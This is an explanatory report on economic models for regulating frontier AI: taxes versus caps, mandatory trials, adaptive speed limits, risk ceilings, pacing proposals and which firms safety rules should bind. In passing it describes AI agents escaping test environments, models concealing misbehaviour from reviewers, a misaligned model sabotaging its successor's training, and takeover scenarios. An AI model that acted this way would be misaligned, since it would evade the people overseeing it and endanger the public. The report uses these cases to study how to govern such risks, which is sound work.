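The table uses a = 12, b = 1 and ε equally likely to be −2 or +2. The best tax is 9 per unit if damage rises steeply and 4 if it rises slowly.

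| | Damage rises steeply (d = 3) | Damage rises slowly (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best scale if the regulator knew ε | 2.5 or 3.5 | 6.7 or 9.3 |
| Scale under the tax | 1 or 5 | 6 or 10 |
| Scale under the cap | 3 | 8 |
| Average net benefit under the tax | 14 | 49 |
| Average net benefit under the cap | 18 | 48 |

In the first column, the developer overreacts to ε and expands to 5 when 3.5 would be best. Damage rises steeply, so this overshoot causes a large loss. The cap doesn't vary with ε, but it is never more than half a unit from the best level.

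A sudden jump in damage from frontier AI is an argument for a cap only if officials know roughly where the jump will come. Damage might stay small, for example, until a system can guide an amateur through making a weapon. If the jump is equally likely to lie anywhere between a scale of 0 and a scale of 10, each extra unit has the same one-in-ten chance of setting off the loss. Expected damage then rises at a constant rate, so d is zero and the formula favours a tax.

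### If the developer does not believe in the danger

Weitzman's regulator lacks information about the firm's costs. In the debate over AI, people disagree more sharply about the damage. In the latest version of their paper (May 2026), Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that has already designed an algorithm and can sell it in two periods. The algorithm benefits its users, but its external harm falls on the whole population and grows with the number of users. The developer is more optimistic than society, and neither side treats the other's opinion as evidence.

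Suppose a product earns its developer 10 but does 100 in damage to others if it turns out to be harmful. The developer puts the probability of harm at 5%, while society puts it at 20%. By society's estimate, the expected damage is 20, which is more than the product earns, so it should stay off the market.

| Policy | What the developer expects to pay | Its decision |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | Release |
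| Tax on realised damage, developer able to pay in full | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Release |
| Same tax, limited to revenue of 10, developer accepts the 20% | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Release |
| Tax in advance on the regulator's estimate of damage | All its revenue | No release |

A tax on realised damage works the same way as liability. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that it leads to the right decisions if the two sides have the same beliefs and the developer can pay. The tax fails if either condition is missing, as the table shows for differing beliefs (second row) and for a developer that cannot pay (third row).

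A tax in advance avoids both problems at the final decision. The regulator charges nothing for a product it considers beneficial and takes all the revenue from one it considers harmful. But such a tax goes wrong in the trial before that decision.

In the model, a trial with m users reveals useful information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes success certain and α is less than 1. For a risky product, the best size is

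m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the population, and Λ is the expected later gain from having the information, per member of the population, divided by the present net loss from each trial user. With N at 100 million, κ at 50 million, α at 0.5 and Λ at 0.3, the best trial has 4.5 million users and a 30% chance of revealing anything.

An optimistic developer has a higher Λ because it bears little of the harm that trial users cause and expects good news more often. If its Λ is 0.6, it will want 18 million users. The chance of success doubles to 60%, but four times as many people use a risky product, and the extra harm cancels the trial's whole benefit to society.

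A tax could shrink this trial to the right size only if the rate were higher for more optimistic developers. Every developer would then claim to be pessimistic, and the regulator could not check whether that was true. A single rate based on the average developer would leave some trials too large and others too small.

A regulator can limit the number of trial users without knowing what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants a trial of at least 4.5 million users, and a limit of 4.5 million leads them all to choose the socially optimal size. After the trial, the regulator approves the product or orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this combination reaches the social optimum and remains effective when developers have limited liability. A tax can match it only by confiscating the revenue of any developer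 that chooses a different size, which makes the tax effectively a limit.

### What the optimum leaves out

The "social optimum" here is the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 5% is correct, the product in the table is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to society, and keeping it off the market is a mistake. The proof shows how a regulator can carry out its judgement when the developer disagrees, but it is not evidence that the judgement is sound.

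The result also takes the algorithm as given. In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer choose how far to depart from existing technology. They found that testing and approval did not guarantee an efficient outcome, because developers might build the wrong thing. The latest version reaches the optimum in a setting without that choice. The omission is serious for frontier AI, since much of the concern is about which systems companies decide to train.

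Even the best trial often reveals nothing. This happens in 70% of trials in the example above, and the product then stays off the market although nobody has shown it to be harmful. Trials also have no use when a release is irreversible, because the regulator could not act on what it learned. In that case, it should allow products that it expects to do more good than harm and forbid the rest.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as evidence that companies do run such trials. In their model, a developer runs one voluntarily only if it expects to bear enough of the external harm itself. Anthropic may well have expected this, because an incident would damage its reputation, but that does not ensure that it chose the trial size society would prefer.

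They also see a precedent in regulatory sandboxes, controlled trials that Britain's financial regulator introduced in 2015 and more than 50 other regulators have since adopted. But sandboxes commonly attract volunteers by relaxing rules for them. The British government's Regulating for Growth Bill would extend this to AI by letting regulators temporarily adjust some requirements for companies in controlled trials (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026). A compulsory trial restricts a developer that would rather release its product to everyone, so experience with volunteers is weak evidence of how well it would work.

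Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on realised damage work well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can enforce payment. This is consistent with Shavell's account of where liability works, but in their model disagreement can also make liability fail, even when the firm can pay.

### A cap on the speed of scaling

Approval after a trial involves only one or two decisions, whereas developers scale up AI systems step by step over years. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore model a firm that chooses a level of technology at every date. The level can represent how widely the firm deploys a system or how far the firm develops it, and the level can never go down. The firm learns about the technology both by scaling up and by waiting.

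The firm benefits when society benefits, but it is more willing to gamble than society is, because it escapes part of the losses or captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know how willing the firm is to gamble, and the firm may also have information that the regulator lacks.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive cap. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and sets the cap at the level on that path. The firm can do as it likes below the cap and pays no tax, but it may not exceed the cap. The regulator raises the cap after good news and holds it in place after bad news.

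Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their Theorem 1 that none of a very wide range of alternatives, including taxes, subsidies and fixed caps, gives society a better worst-case guarantee than this speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes to gamble. If the firm knows nothing beyond what the regulator knows, the regulator can't do better than dictate the path, so no rule can guarantee more than that path would yield. The harder part of the proof is to show that the speed limit never yields less. A firm under the limit can depart from the regulator's path only by moving more slowly, so they have to show that its slowness does society no harm.

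Suppose the next step up in scale would give society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 30 if it is bad, and that the firm counts all of the gain but only a fifth of the loss. Society should take the step if the probability of bad technology is below 25%, but the firm would take it at any probability below 62.5%. Whenever the firm holds back, society would also hold back given the same information.

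A regulator who puts the probability of harm at 20% permits the step and expects society to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the firm first runs a private test, there is a one-in-four chance that the result raises the probability to 70%, and otherwise it lowers it to about 3%. The firm stops after a bad result, so society's expected gain rises to 6.5 even though the regulator never sees the result. If the test is instead equally likely to put the probability at 40% or at zero, the firm goes ahead in both cases and society's expected gain is still 2. A regulator who could see that second test's result would stop the firm at 40%, which would raise the expected gain to 5, so the cap does not replace access to the firm's evidence.

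The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm but not errors in the regulator's own estimates. If the true probability in the example is 40% rather than the regulator's estimate of 20%, permitting the step causes an expected loss to society of 6. A worst-case guarantee is also cautious, so a regulator who understood the firm well might design a tax that does better on average.

### Rules a regulator will not want to abandon

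A rule that looks good when adopted can still fail because everyone expects the regulator to drop it. If a regulator freezes a technology for ten years and favorable evidence arrives in the third year, it will want to lift the freeze, and a firm that foresees this will spend the first two years preparing to expand. Economists call a rule time-consistent if the regulator would never prefer to switch to another. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's definition, at no point can another rule do at least as well for society against every possible firm and better against some.

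The adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee for every kind of firm, provided that the technology has finitely many possible levels (Theorem 2). Any other rule with that guarantee must contain the same cap and add taxes or payments below it. If these charges fall as the firm approaches the cap, they encourage it to keep going even when its private information is bad. The regulator would later want to flatten them, because flat charges would make the firm more willing to stop. A cap without taxes or payments gives the regulator no such reason to change the rule.

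The theorem assumes that the regulator's aims never change. Under that assumption, it rules out one reason for abandoning a rule, which is that the rule no longer serves the regulator's original purpose. The regulator may still abandon the rule if its aims change, for example after an election or because a developer persuades legislators to value the developer's profits more highly.

The same approach can also cover the possibility that slower scaling gives safety research more time. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology become good at a rate that falls as its scale grows. The regulator accounts for this when working out its path, and the cap based on that path keeps both properties.

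### Where a speed limit could fail

A regulator can cap only what it can observe, and the "level" of an AI system has no obvious measure. A cap on the number of users doesn't stop the developer from expanding its internal use, and this year's escapes happened during testing. A cap on chips allows more capable systems each year as algorithms improve. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how to monitor and enforce the limits and who should set them.

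In the model, a firm that exceeds the cap faces an infinite penalty, so it never does. A real fine cannot exceed the firm's assets. Suppose a firm has assets of 10 and gains 4 by exceeding the cap, and the regulator detects 30% of breaches. The expected fine is at most 3, so the firm will break the rule. Limited liability therefore weakens a cap backed by fines just as it weakens the threat of lawsuits. A power to halt deployment, such as the Commission's power over access to the European market, is much closer to what the theorems assume. But that power is useless once a model's weights are public, and a cap on one developer may give the lead to a rival that no regulator controls.

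The model also allows only two kinds of technology, good ones that become more valuable with scale and bad ones that become more harmful, so the smaller scale is always safer. Defensive cybersecurity may work differently. For example, releasing a tool to a small group of users might be equally likely to bring society a gain of 16 or a loss of 10, depending on whether attackers copy it before most defenders have it. Wide release would bring a guaranteed gain of 4, which is better for society than the small release's average of 3. But a firm that counts only a fifth of the losses values the small release at 7, so it holds back. This leaves society worse off by 1 on average, and a cap cannot make the firm move faster.

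Firms also slow down for reasons unrelated to danger. A dominant company might delay a safe and useful model to protect sales of an older one. Koh and Sanguanmoo exclude this case by assuming that whatever benefits society also benefits the firm. A speed limit therefore works best in a market where companies are eager to expand, which fairly describes frontier AI in 2026.

### Approval before release

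Under a full approval system, like the one for new medicines, a developer may not release a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe. The American AI Security Act would be weaker, because a developer could release its model after at most 60 days even if the review was unfinished. In practice, the review could do little more than delay the release.

The main objection to requiring approval is that the agency knows less than the developer, so it will hold up useful products without reliably stopping dangerous ones. Its officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because they are blamed if they approve a product that does damage, while few people notice the benefits lost when they reject a good one.

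The objection is strong because AI products have short lives. A model might be worth 12 during the one year before its successor replaces it and have a 5% chance of doing damage of 100, which is an expected harm of 5. A 60-day review would lose about 2 in benefits, so it must prevent at least 40% of the expected harm to be worthwhile, even if it never rejects a safe model. An agency that could not tell safe models from harmful ones and rejected one in ten at random would prevent only 0.5 of expected harm, while its delays and rejections would lose about 3 in benefits.

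Guerreiro and colleagues reply that the central problem is less about extracting secrets from a well-informed developer than about learning of risks that neither the regulator nor the developer understands yet. An agency that requires a trial can produce new evidence, so it does not have to start out knowing more than the company. This argument is persuasive for dangers that a trial can reveal, but much less so for misbehaviour that a model has learned to conceal. Specialists can measure how much a model helps with a biological weapon, for example, and a review that did so might well prevent 40% of the expected harm.

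An approval system also needs a rule for what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the product stays off the market, because the regulator sends a product to trial only if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. The American bill does the opposite and allows release. That suits the AI model in the last example, whose expected harm of 5 is well below its benefit of 12. But if the chance of damage were 20%, the expected harm would be 20, and the developer should not release the model without better evidence. A single default for all AI models would therefore be wrong in one of these two cases.

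## Capping risk when a rival may catch up

Slowing one country's developers may achieve little if a foreign rival overtakes them. Proposals made in 2026 to "pace" frontier AI, or deliberately slow its development, therefore tend to include two limits. One is a risk ceiling, a legal maximum on the hazard (the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet). The other is a limit on delay, so that the regulated developers keep their lead. Whether a government can meet both limits depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that rate.

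### The pacing proposals

In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for domestic law. The nonprofit calls these proposals tentative.

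The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute (the processing capacity of their chips) to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training better models. Engineers could still find efficiencies and stockpile training data, so some progress would continue.

Another option is to require companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of its code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then give the improvements to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

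A lag rule would let companies use AI models for AI research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would postpone when a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training.

The last option is a risk ceiling, for example 1% existential risk per company per month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if officials can run it well, because a company with safer methods could advance faster. It admits that the estimates would be subjective. Companies would press the assessors for low figures, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The 1% figure is also very permissive by the standards of other industries, such as American aviation,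 where the rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even an extra year or two spent making models follow human intentions could greatly reduce the risk. He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. He still called a halt infeasible and undesirable.

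The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from American models and methods, so the project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (not Gans, whose model of learning through use appeared earlier), examines whether a regulator can keep both promises. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

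Danger comes from two sources. State hazard builds up the longer a model of a given ability operates, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard arises with each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, regardless of the speed of the advance.

Suppose running the current model carries a 1% risk each month and advancing to the next one adds 3%. The total risk is 5% if the developer advances after two months and 15% if it waits twelve, unless researchers use the extra ten months to make both models safer. Most of the benefit of a delay therefore comes from what people learn in the meantime. But an early pause helps a little even if they learn nothing. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start would lower the risk of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and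 the developer then passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous stages.

The full expression is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The state hazard is h(F), the step hazard per unit of capability is k(F), and the speed of advance is v. The stock of safety knowledge, S, protects the current model and every later one. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard.

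### The minimum learning time

Let c be the ceiling. When the final model arrives, its state hazard alone must be below c, so h(1) × e^(−S) ≤ c. Rearranging gives the knowledge that the developer needs by then:

S ≥ ln[h(1)/c].

If knowledge can grow by at most m a month, the developer needs at least

T = ln[h(1)/c] / m

months to acquire it. Pausing or reordering the research cannot shorten this time. It is a minimum because m assumes that the developer devotes all its compute to safety research, which leaves nothing for building the final model.

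In Gan's scenario, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1, and a constant hazard of 2.82 a month means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so bringing it down to the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings (ln 57 ≈ 4.05).

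A developer that uses 5% of its compute for safety adds 0.086 to S each month, which cuts every later hazard by 8.3%. Using all its compute for safety would multiply this rate by only 2.74, to a maximum of 0.236 a month, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. At that rate, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

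The developer has 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and a permitted delay of 12. That is longer than the 17.2-month minimum, which assumes that safety research is as productive as the scenario supposes. At half that productivity, the minimum would be over 34 months. If productivity is below 0.57 of the assumed value (17.2/30), both promises become impossible to keep, whatever rule the regulator chooses.

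### Learning first and catching up later

A policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay comes close to this limit. For the first year, the developer stops improving its models and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the original development schedule one year late. Because compute doubles every six months in the scenario, the developer can then keep to that schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

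The policy must also deal with step hazard, which equals state hazard at the final advance. It therefore needs one more halving, for a total of 4.74 of knowledge, and it meets both guarantees if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

At a productivity of 0.69, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%. The paper compares this with a 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% was calculated at the higher, assumed productivity. At that productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a risk of 2%.

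Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months. Over five years they would lose only 13% of the value of those services, because the later years, with far more compute, account for most of that value. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the assumed value could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and some service to customers afterwards, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1% and leave a risk of 8%.

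The 30 months without customers are a serious practical problem. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling under any rule, but a company without sales might not be able to pay for that growth. If its compute stopped growing, it could not return to the original schedule with an eighth of its capacity.

The result also depends heavily on how long the rival takes to catch up. Gan's formulas give the following limits for shorter delays with the same ceiling.

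| Delay the regulator can allow | Both promises impossible if productivity is below | Learn-then-replay works if productivity is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |

If the rival needs only four months to catch up, the policy fails even if safety research is as productive as assumed. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year assumes that Chinese developers will fall behind once they have no new American models to learn from. A regulator that relied on this estimate would be betting on how long the rival takes to catch up, as well as on how productive safety research is.

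### Which rule is safest when productivity is unknown

A risk ceiling fixes the hazard, so development takes longer if safety research is less productive than assumed. The scenario's ceiling delays development by 25 months if the research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum shares fix the dates instead, so less productive research raises the risk. This resembles Weitzman's contrast between prices and quantities.

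Gan compared six rules across ten versions of the safety technology. The versions differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether the danger continues after the final model arrives. Gan set each rule to use one year of delay, except the minimum share for safety alone, which uses none. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe was 75% in every version. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off that probability, with a minus sign marking a rise.

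| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Range over ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Pause, with the freed compute used for safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 to 67.8 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | −24.5 to 73.7 |
| Lag on models used for research | 6.8 | −12.1 | −12.1 to 36.0 |
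| Minimum share for safety alone, taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 to 43.7 |

A ceiling can raise the risk because of when it slows development. At full speed, the hazard does not reach the ceiling until month 13, when the models are already dangerous. The developer then slows down and operates those models just below the limit for many more months. A monthly hazard of 2% adds up to a 21% risk over a year, far more than the risk from a single month at 5%. The scenario's ceiling, held for 30 months, would permit a total risk of 77%, slightly more than at full speed.

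An early delay adds much less risk than a late one. The net benefit of pausing for a month is roughly m × A − w, where m is the knowledge gained that month, A is the total hazard still to come and w is the hazard of operating the current model. At the start of the scenario, with the usual spending on safety, the net benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As development proceeds, w rises and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9 onwards, another month of waiting adds more risk than it removes.

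The AI Futures Project holds nearly the opposite view and wants most of the slowdown to come late, when moving too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. The ten versions give this view some support. If safety research triples in productivity as capability rises, or if it grows with the amount of compute, the ceiling does better than the minimum shares, but only by two or three points. It does about 40 points worse when safety research is a quarter as productive. A regulator that cannot tell these cases apart has a good reason to prefer the minimum shares.

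The ceiling performs poorly partly because the simulated developer slows down only when it reaches the limit, whereas learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling by preparing a year ahead. The results also depend on holding full-speed risk at 75%. If weaker safety research makes full speed more dangerous too, the scenario's ceiling lowers the risk at half productivity from 93.5% to 88.1%, but with nearly 33 months of delay. A ceiling therefore looks much more useful alongside a duty to build safety knowledge early than on its own.

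### One group's judgments

The numbers in this comparison come from a worked example, not from measurements. The AI Futures Project supposed that a full-speed transition would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that good regulation could reduce that chance to about 40%. It said it was highly uncertain and gave the figures as an illustration. Gan then inferred how productive safety research is by assuming that a one-year pause at the start would cause the fall to 40%, which the AI Futures Project had not claimed.

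Many people put the danger much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. The limits of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same at those probabilities, but only because Gan lowers the risk ceiling in proportion. If full-speed risk is 10% and the ceiling stays at 0.0492, the minimum learning time falls to about six months, and keeping both promises becomes impossible only if productivity is below 0.21 of the assumed level. A regulator that thinks the danger is smaller therefore has a much easier task, unless it also lowers the ceiling.

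*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the results. The paper's model assumes that developers comply and that assessors can measure the hazard. In June, METR could not robustly estimate one AI model's ability, so an assessor asked whether a company's hazard was 1% or 3% a month would have little evidence for an answer. The paper's model also represents the rival only as a fixed limit on delay.

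### The race objection

The usual objection to unilateral rules is that developers who do not follow them would take the lead. A country that slowed down would put itself at a disadvantage, and a government or company that might take less care would build the dangerous system anyway. Amodei accepts much of this argument, and it is one of his reasons for rejecting a halt.

The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous full speed would be. Suppose that racing guarantees victory, and that a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control of AI. In Gan's main scenario, learn-then-replay reduces the risk of losing control from 75% to 2%, so it would be worth accepting up to a 74% chance that the rival wins. If the full-speed risk is only 10% and safety research reduces the hazard in the same proportion, the break-even chance falls to about 10%. Someone who thinks a rival's victory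 is half as bad as a catastrophe would accept about 20% in that case. Two officials with the same view of China may therefore disagree about pacing because they have different views of how dangerous AI is.

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This safeguard is reasonable, but it works only if American officials notice China's progress in time, and it means abandoning the risk ceiling at what may be the most dangerous moment. The AI Futures Project also says that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if the race sped up, China might soon obtain the same abilities. Spending time on security could lengthen the American lead, but this also supports requiring better security without slowing AI development.

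The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives a broader reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing that governments sacrifice safety rules for a lead that will not last, because AI capabilities spread within months. He also disputes that deregulation speeds up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He doesn't think it makes a country more secure either, because weak safeguards give enemies and terrorists better tools. When every country deregulates for these reasons, he argues, all of them end up less safe.

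Abiri's point about short leads weakens the case for both racing and slowing down unilaterally. A lead of only months would not survive a year of delay, and the four-month row in the table shows how hard the two promises then become to keep. His argument supports joint restraint and domestic rules that do not delay frontier development.

Some safety rules would not help a rival catch up. For example, a rule could require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and take it from the compute that serves customers, which would leave the date of every advance unchanged. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that such a rule could reduce the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, if companies do most of the safety work early. Customers would give up services equal to about two months of supply during the transition. The estimate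 uses the same worked example as the other results, so its size is no more certain than theirs.

### Moving development abroad

A strict country may also lose its own developers. Pacing rules are more likely to cause this than product rules, because they restrict research inside the company, and a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Europe can regulate foreign companies by controlling access to its market, but a limit on domestic research does not apply to companies that train their models elsewhere.

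Even one company's departure could undo much of the benefit. Suppose three companies contribute equally to the danger in Gan's main scenario. If all three followed learn-then-replay, the total risk would be 2%. If one moved abroad and continued at full speed, the total would rise to about 38%. Published safety research would reduce that figure to the extent that the departing company used it.

A frontier developer's threat to move abroad is more credible against permanent rules than against a one-year delay. The developer needs very large data centres, with power and chips to run them, and could hardly build replacements abroad within a year, although it might rent some capacity. The home government could also make leaving harder by applying the rule to the company's research wherever it takes place, or by attaching conditions to chip exports.

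### What companies and governments did in 2026

The clearest evidence for the race objection is Anthropic's change to its own safety policy. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the revised policy dropped that commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause policy with that exception offers little protection in a close race.

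Yet companies did pause later that year, after their agents escaped from test environments. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the remaining training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model.

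These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but they were partial and mostly short. Each company decided what to stop and when to resume, and it acted after an incident, whereas Gan's most effective policies take effect before the dangerous models exist. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would not have prevented the escapes. OpenAI says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single laboratory.

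Governments have been less willing to slow down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, treated Amodei's appeal as an attempt to hold China back. The two governments still moved towards limited cooperation in September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

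A hotline lets one side warn the other of an accident, but it does not limit how fast either side develops AI. An agreement that did could affect pacing more than any choice between domestic rules. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States can gain at most about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. With a delay of three years instead of one, Gan's 17.2 months of learning would have to fit into 54 months, and keeping both promises would become impossible only if safety research were less than a third as productive as the scenario assumes. But if the agreement collapsed after chips had accumulated for years, developers could use them all at once, and the final stage of development might then be faster than if nobody had paused.

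## Which firms a safety rule should bind

Every national or international limit on AI has to specify which firms must obey it. The choice is difficult because several companies usually work on an AI product before it reaches the public, and a duty on one of them changes what the others do.

### From the model to the product

Suppose a bank buys an AI assistant that screens loan applications. A frontier developer trained the underlying model, and a cloud company runs it. Another firm may have fine-tuned the model by training it further on specialised data such as old loan files. An application developer then built the product and sold it to the bank.

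*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this chain with older AI systems that did a single task. Their developers often worked closely with the customer, so both sides had a fair idea of what could go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee much of what others will build on it.

Responsibility for an accident is hard to assign when one firm develops a model and another fine-tunes it. Courts generally hold a firm liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and telephone makers are not liable for crimes people organise by phone. American law on faulty components also assumes that a court can distinguish the component from the finished product. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court would have to work out who altered what and how each change contributed to the harm. The EU's AI Act settles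 some of these cases in advance by treating a firm that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, as the system's provider.

Lawmakers can attach duties to models, uses or companies. Rules for models cover any model that meets a technical criterion, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Rules for uses cover activities such as lending or hiring, so they mostly bind application developers and their customers. Rules for companies cover all of a firm's AI work once the firm is large enough.

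### How a weak rule can backfire

A safety rule that binds the wrong firm can make the finished product less safe, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their basic model has one frontier developer and one application developer. The regulator first announces a floor, the minimum safety level that a firm must reach. The firms agree how to split the revenue, and the frontier developer decides how safe to make its model. The application developer then either improves safety further or abandons the product. If it abandons the product, neither firm earns anything.

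Customers pay more for a safer product, and each further unit of safety costs more than the last. Let g be the safety that the frontier developer provides and s the safety of the finished product. If all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally, the payoffs are

frontier developer: s/2 − g²

application developer: s/2 − (s − g)².

With no rule, each firm adds safety until another unit would cost more than its half of the revenue from that unit. Both stop at 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

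Now suppose the law requires only the application developer to bring the product's safety up to 0.4. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule causes safety to fall to 0.4. The frontier developer can now stop spending on safety because its partner must make up the difference. Its share of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend, so it earns 0.20 instead of 0.1875.

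The application developer now supplies all of the safety and earns 0.04, which is still better than abandoning the product. The public gets a less safe product, even though the firms' combined spending on safety rises from 0.125 to 0.16, because one firm doing all the work pays more for each unit of safety than two firms sharing it.

Every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A frontier developer that adds nothing earns half the floor, which exceeds the 0.1875 it earns by adding 0.25 once the floor is above 0.375. With a lower floor, it keeps adding 0.25 and the rule changes nothing. With a floor of 0.5 or more, safety cannot fall below 0.5 as long as the firms still make the product.

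Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result (Theorem 3.1). Some floor below the unregulated level always backfires if the floor binds only the application developer, costs rise with the square of the safety added, and both firms receive some of the revenue. The danger is greater when the frontier developer takes more of the revenue. With a 20% share, the harmful floors run from 0.45 to 0.5, and with an 80% share they start at about 0.30. In the paper's example, the firms bargain over the split after learning that the floor will be 0.49. The frontier developer ends up with 88% of the revenue, and the application developer only breaks even.

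### A rule that both firms would want

Suppose instead that the frontier developer must provide at least 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Each firm then adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The product is twice as safe as it was without a rule, and each firm earns a third more.

The two firms could not reach this outcome by a promise alone. If the frontier developer provided 0.5, the application developer would do better to add only 0.25, which would earn it 0.3125 and leave its partner with 0.125. The frontier developer foresees this and holds back too. Each firm ignores the revenue its safety work brings the other, so both do too little even by their own standards. A law that binds both firms acts as a commitment device because it lets each rely on the other to do its part.

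Theorem 3.2 extends this to any split that gives both firms a share. If the law makes each firm add the same small amount beyond what it would add without a rule, both earn more.

The table compares these cases with two others, using the same formulas and an equal split.

| Floor | Frontier developer adds | Application developer adds | Total safety | Frontier developer earns | Application developer earns |
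|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on the application developer | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 on the application developer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
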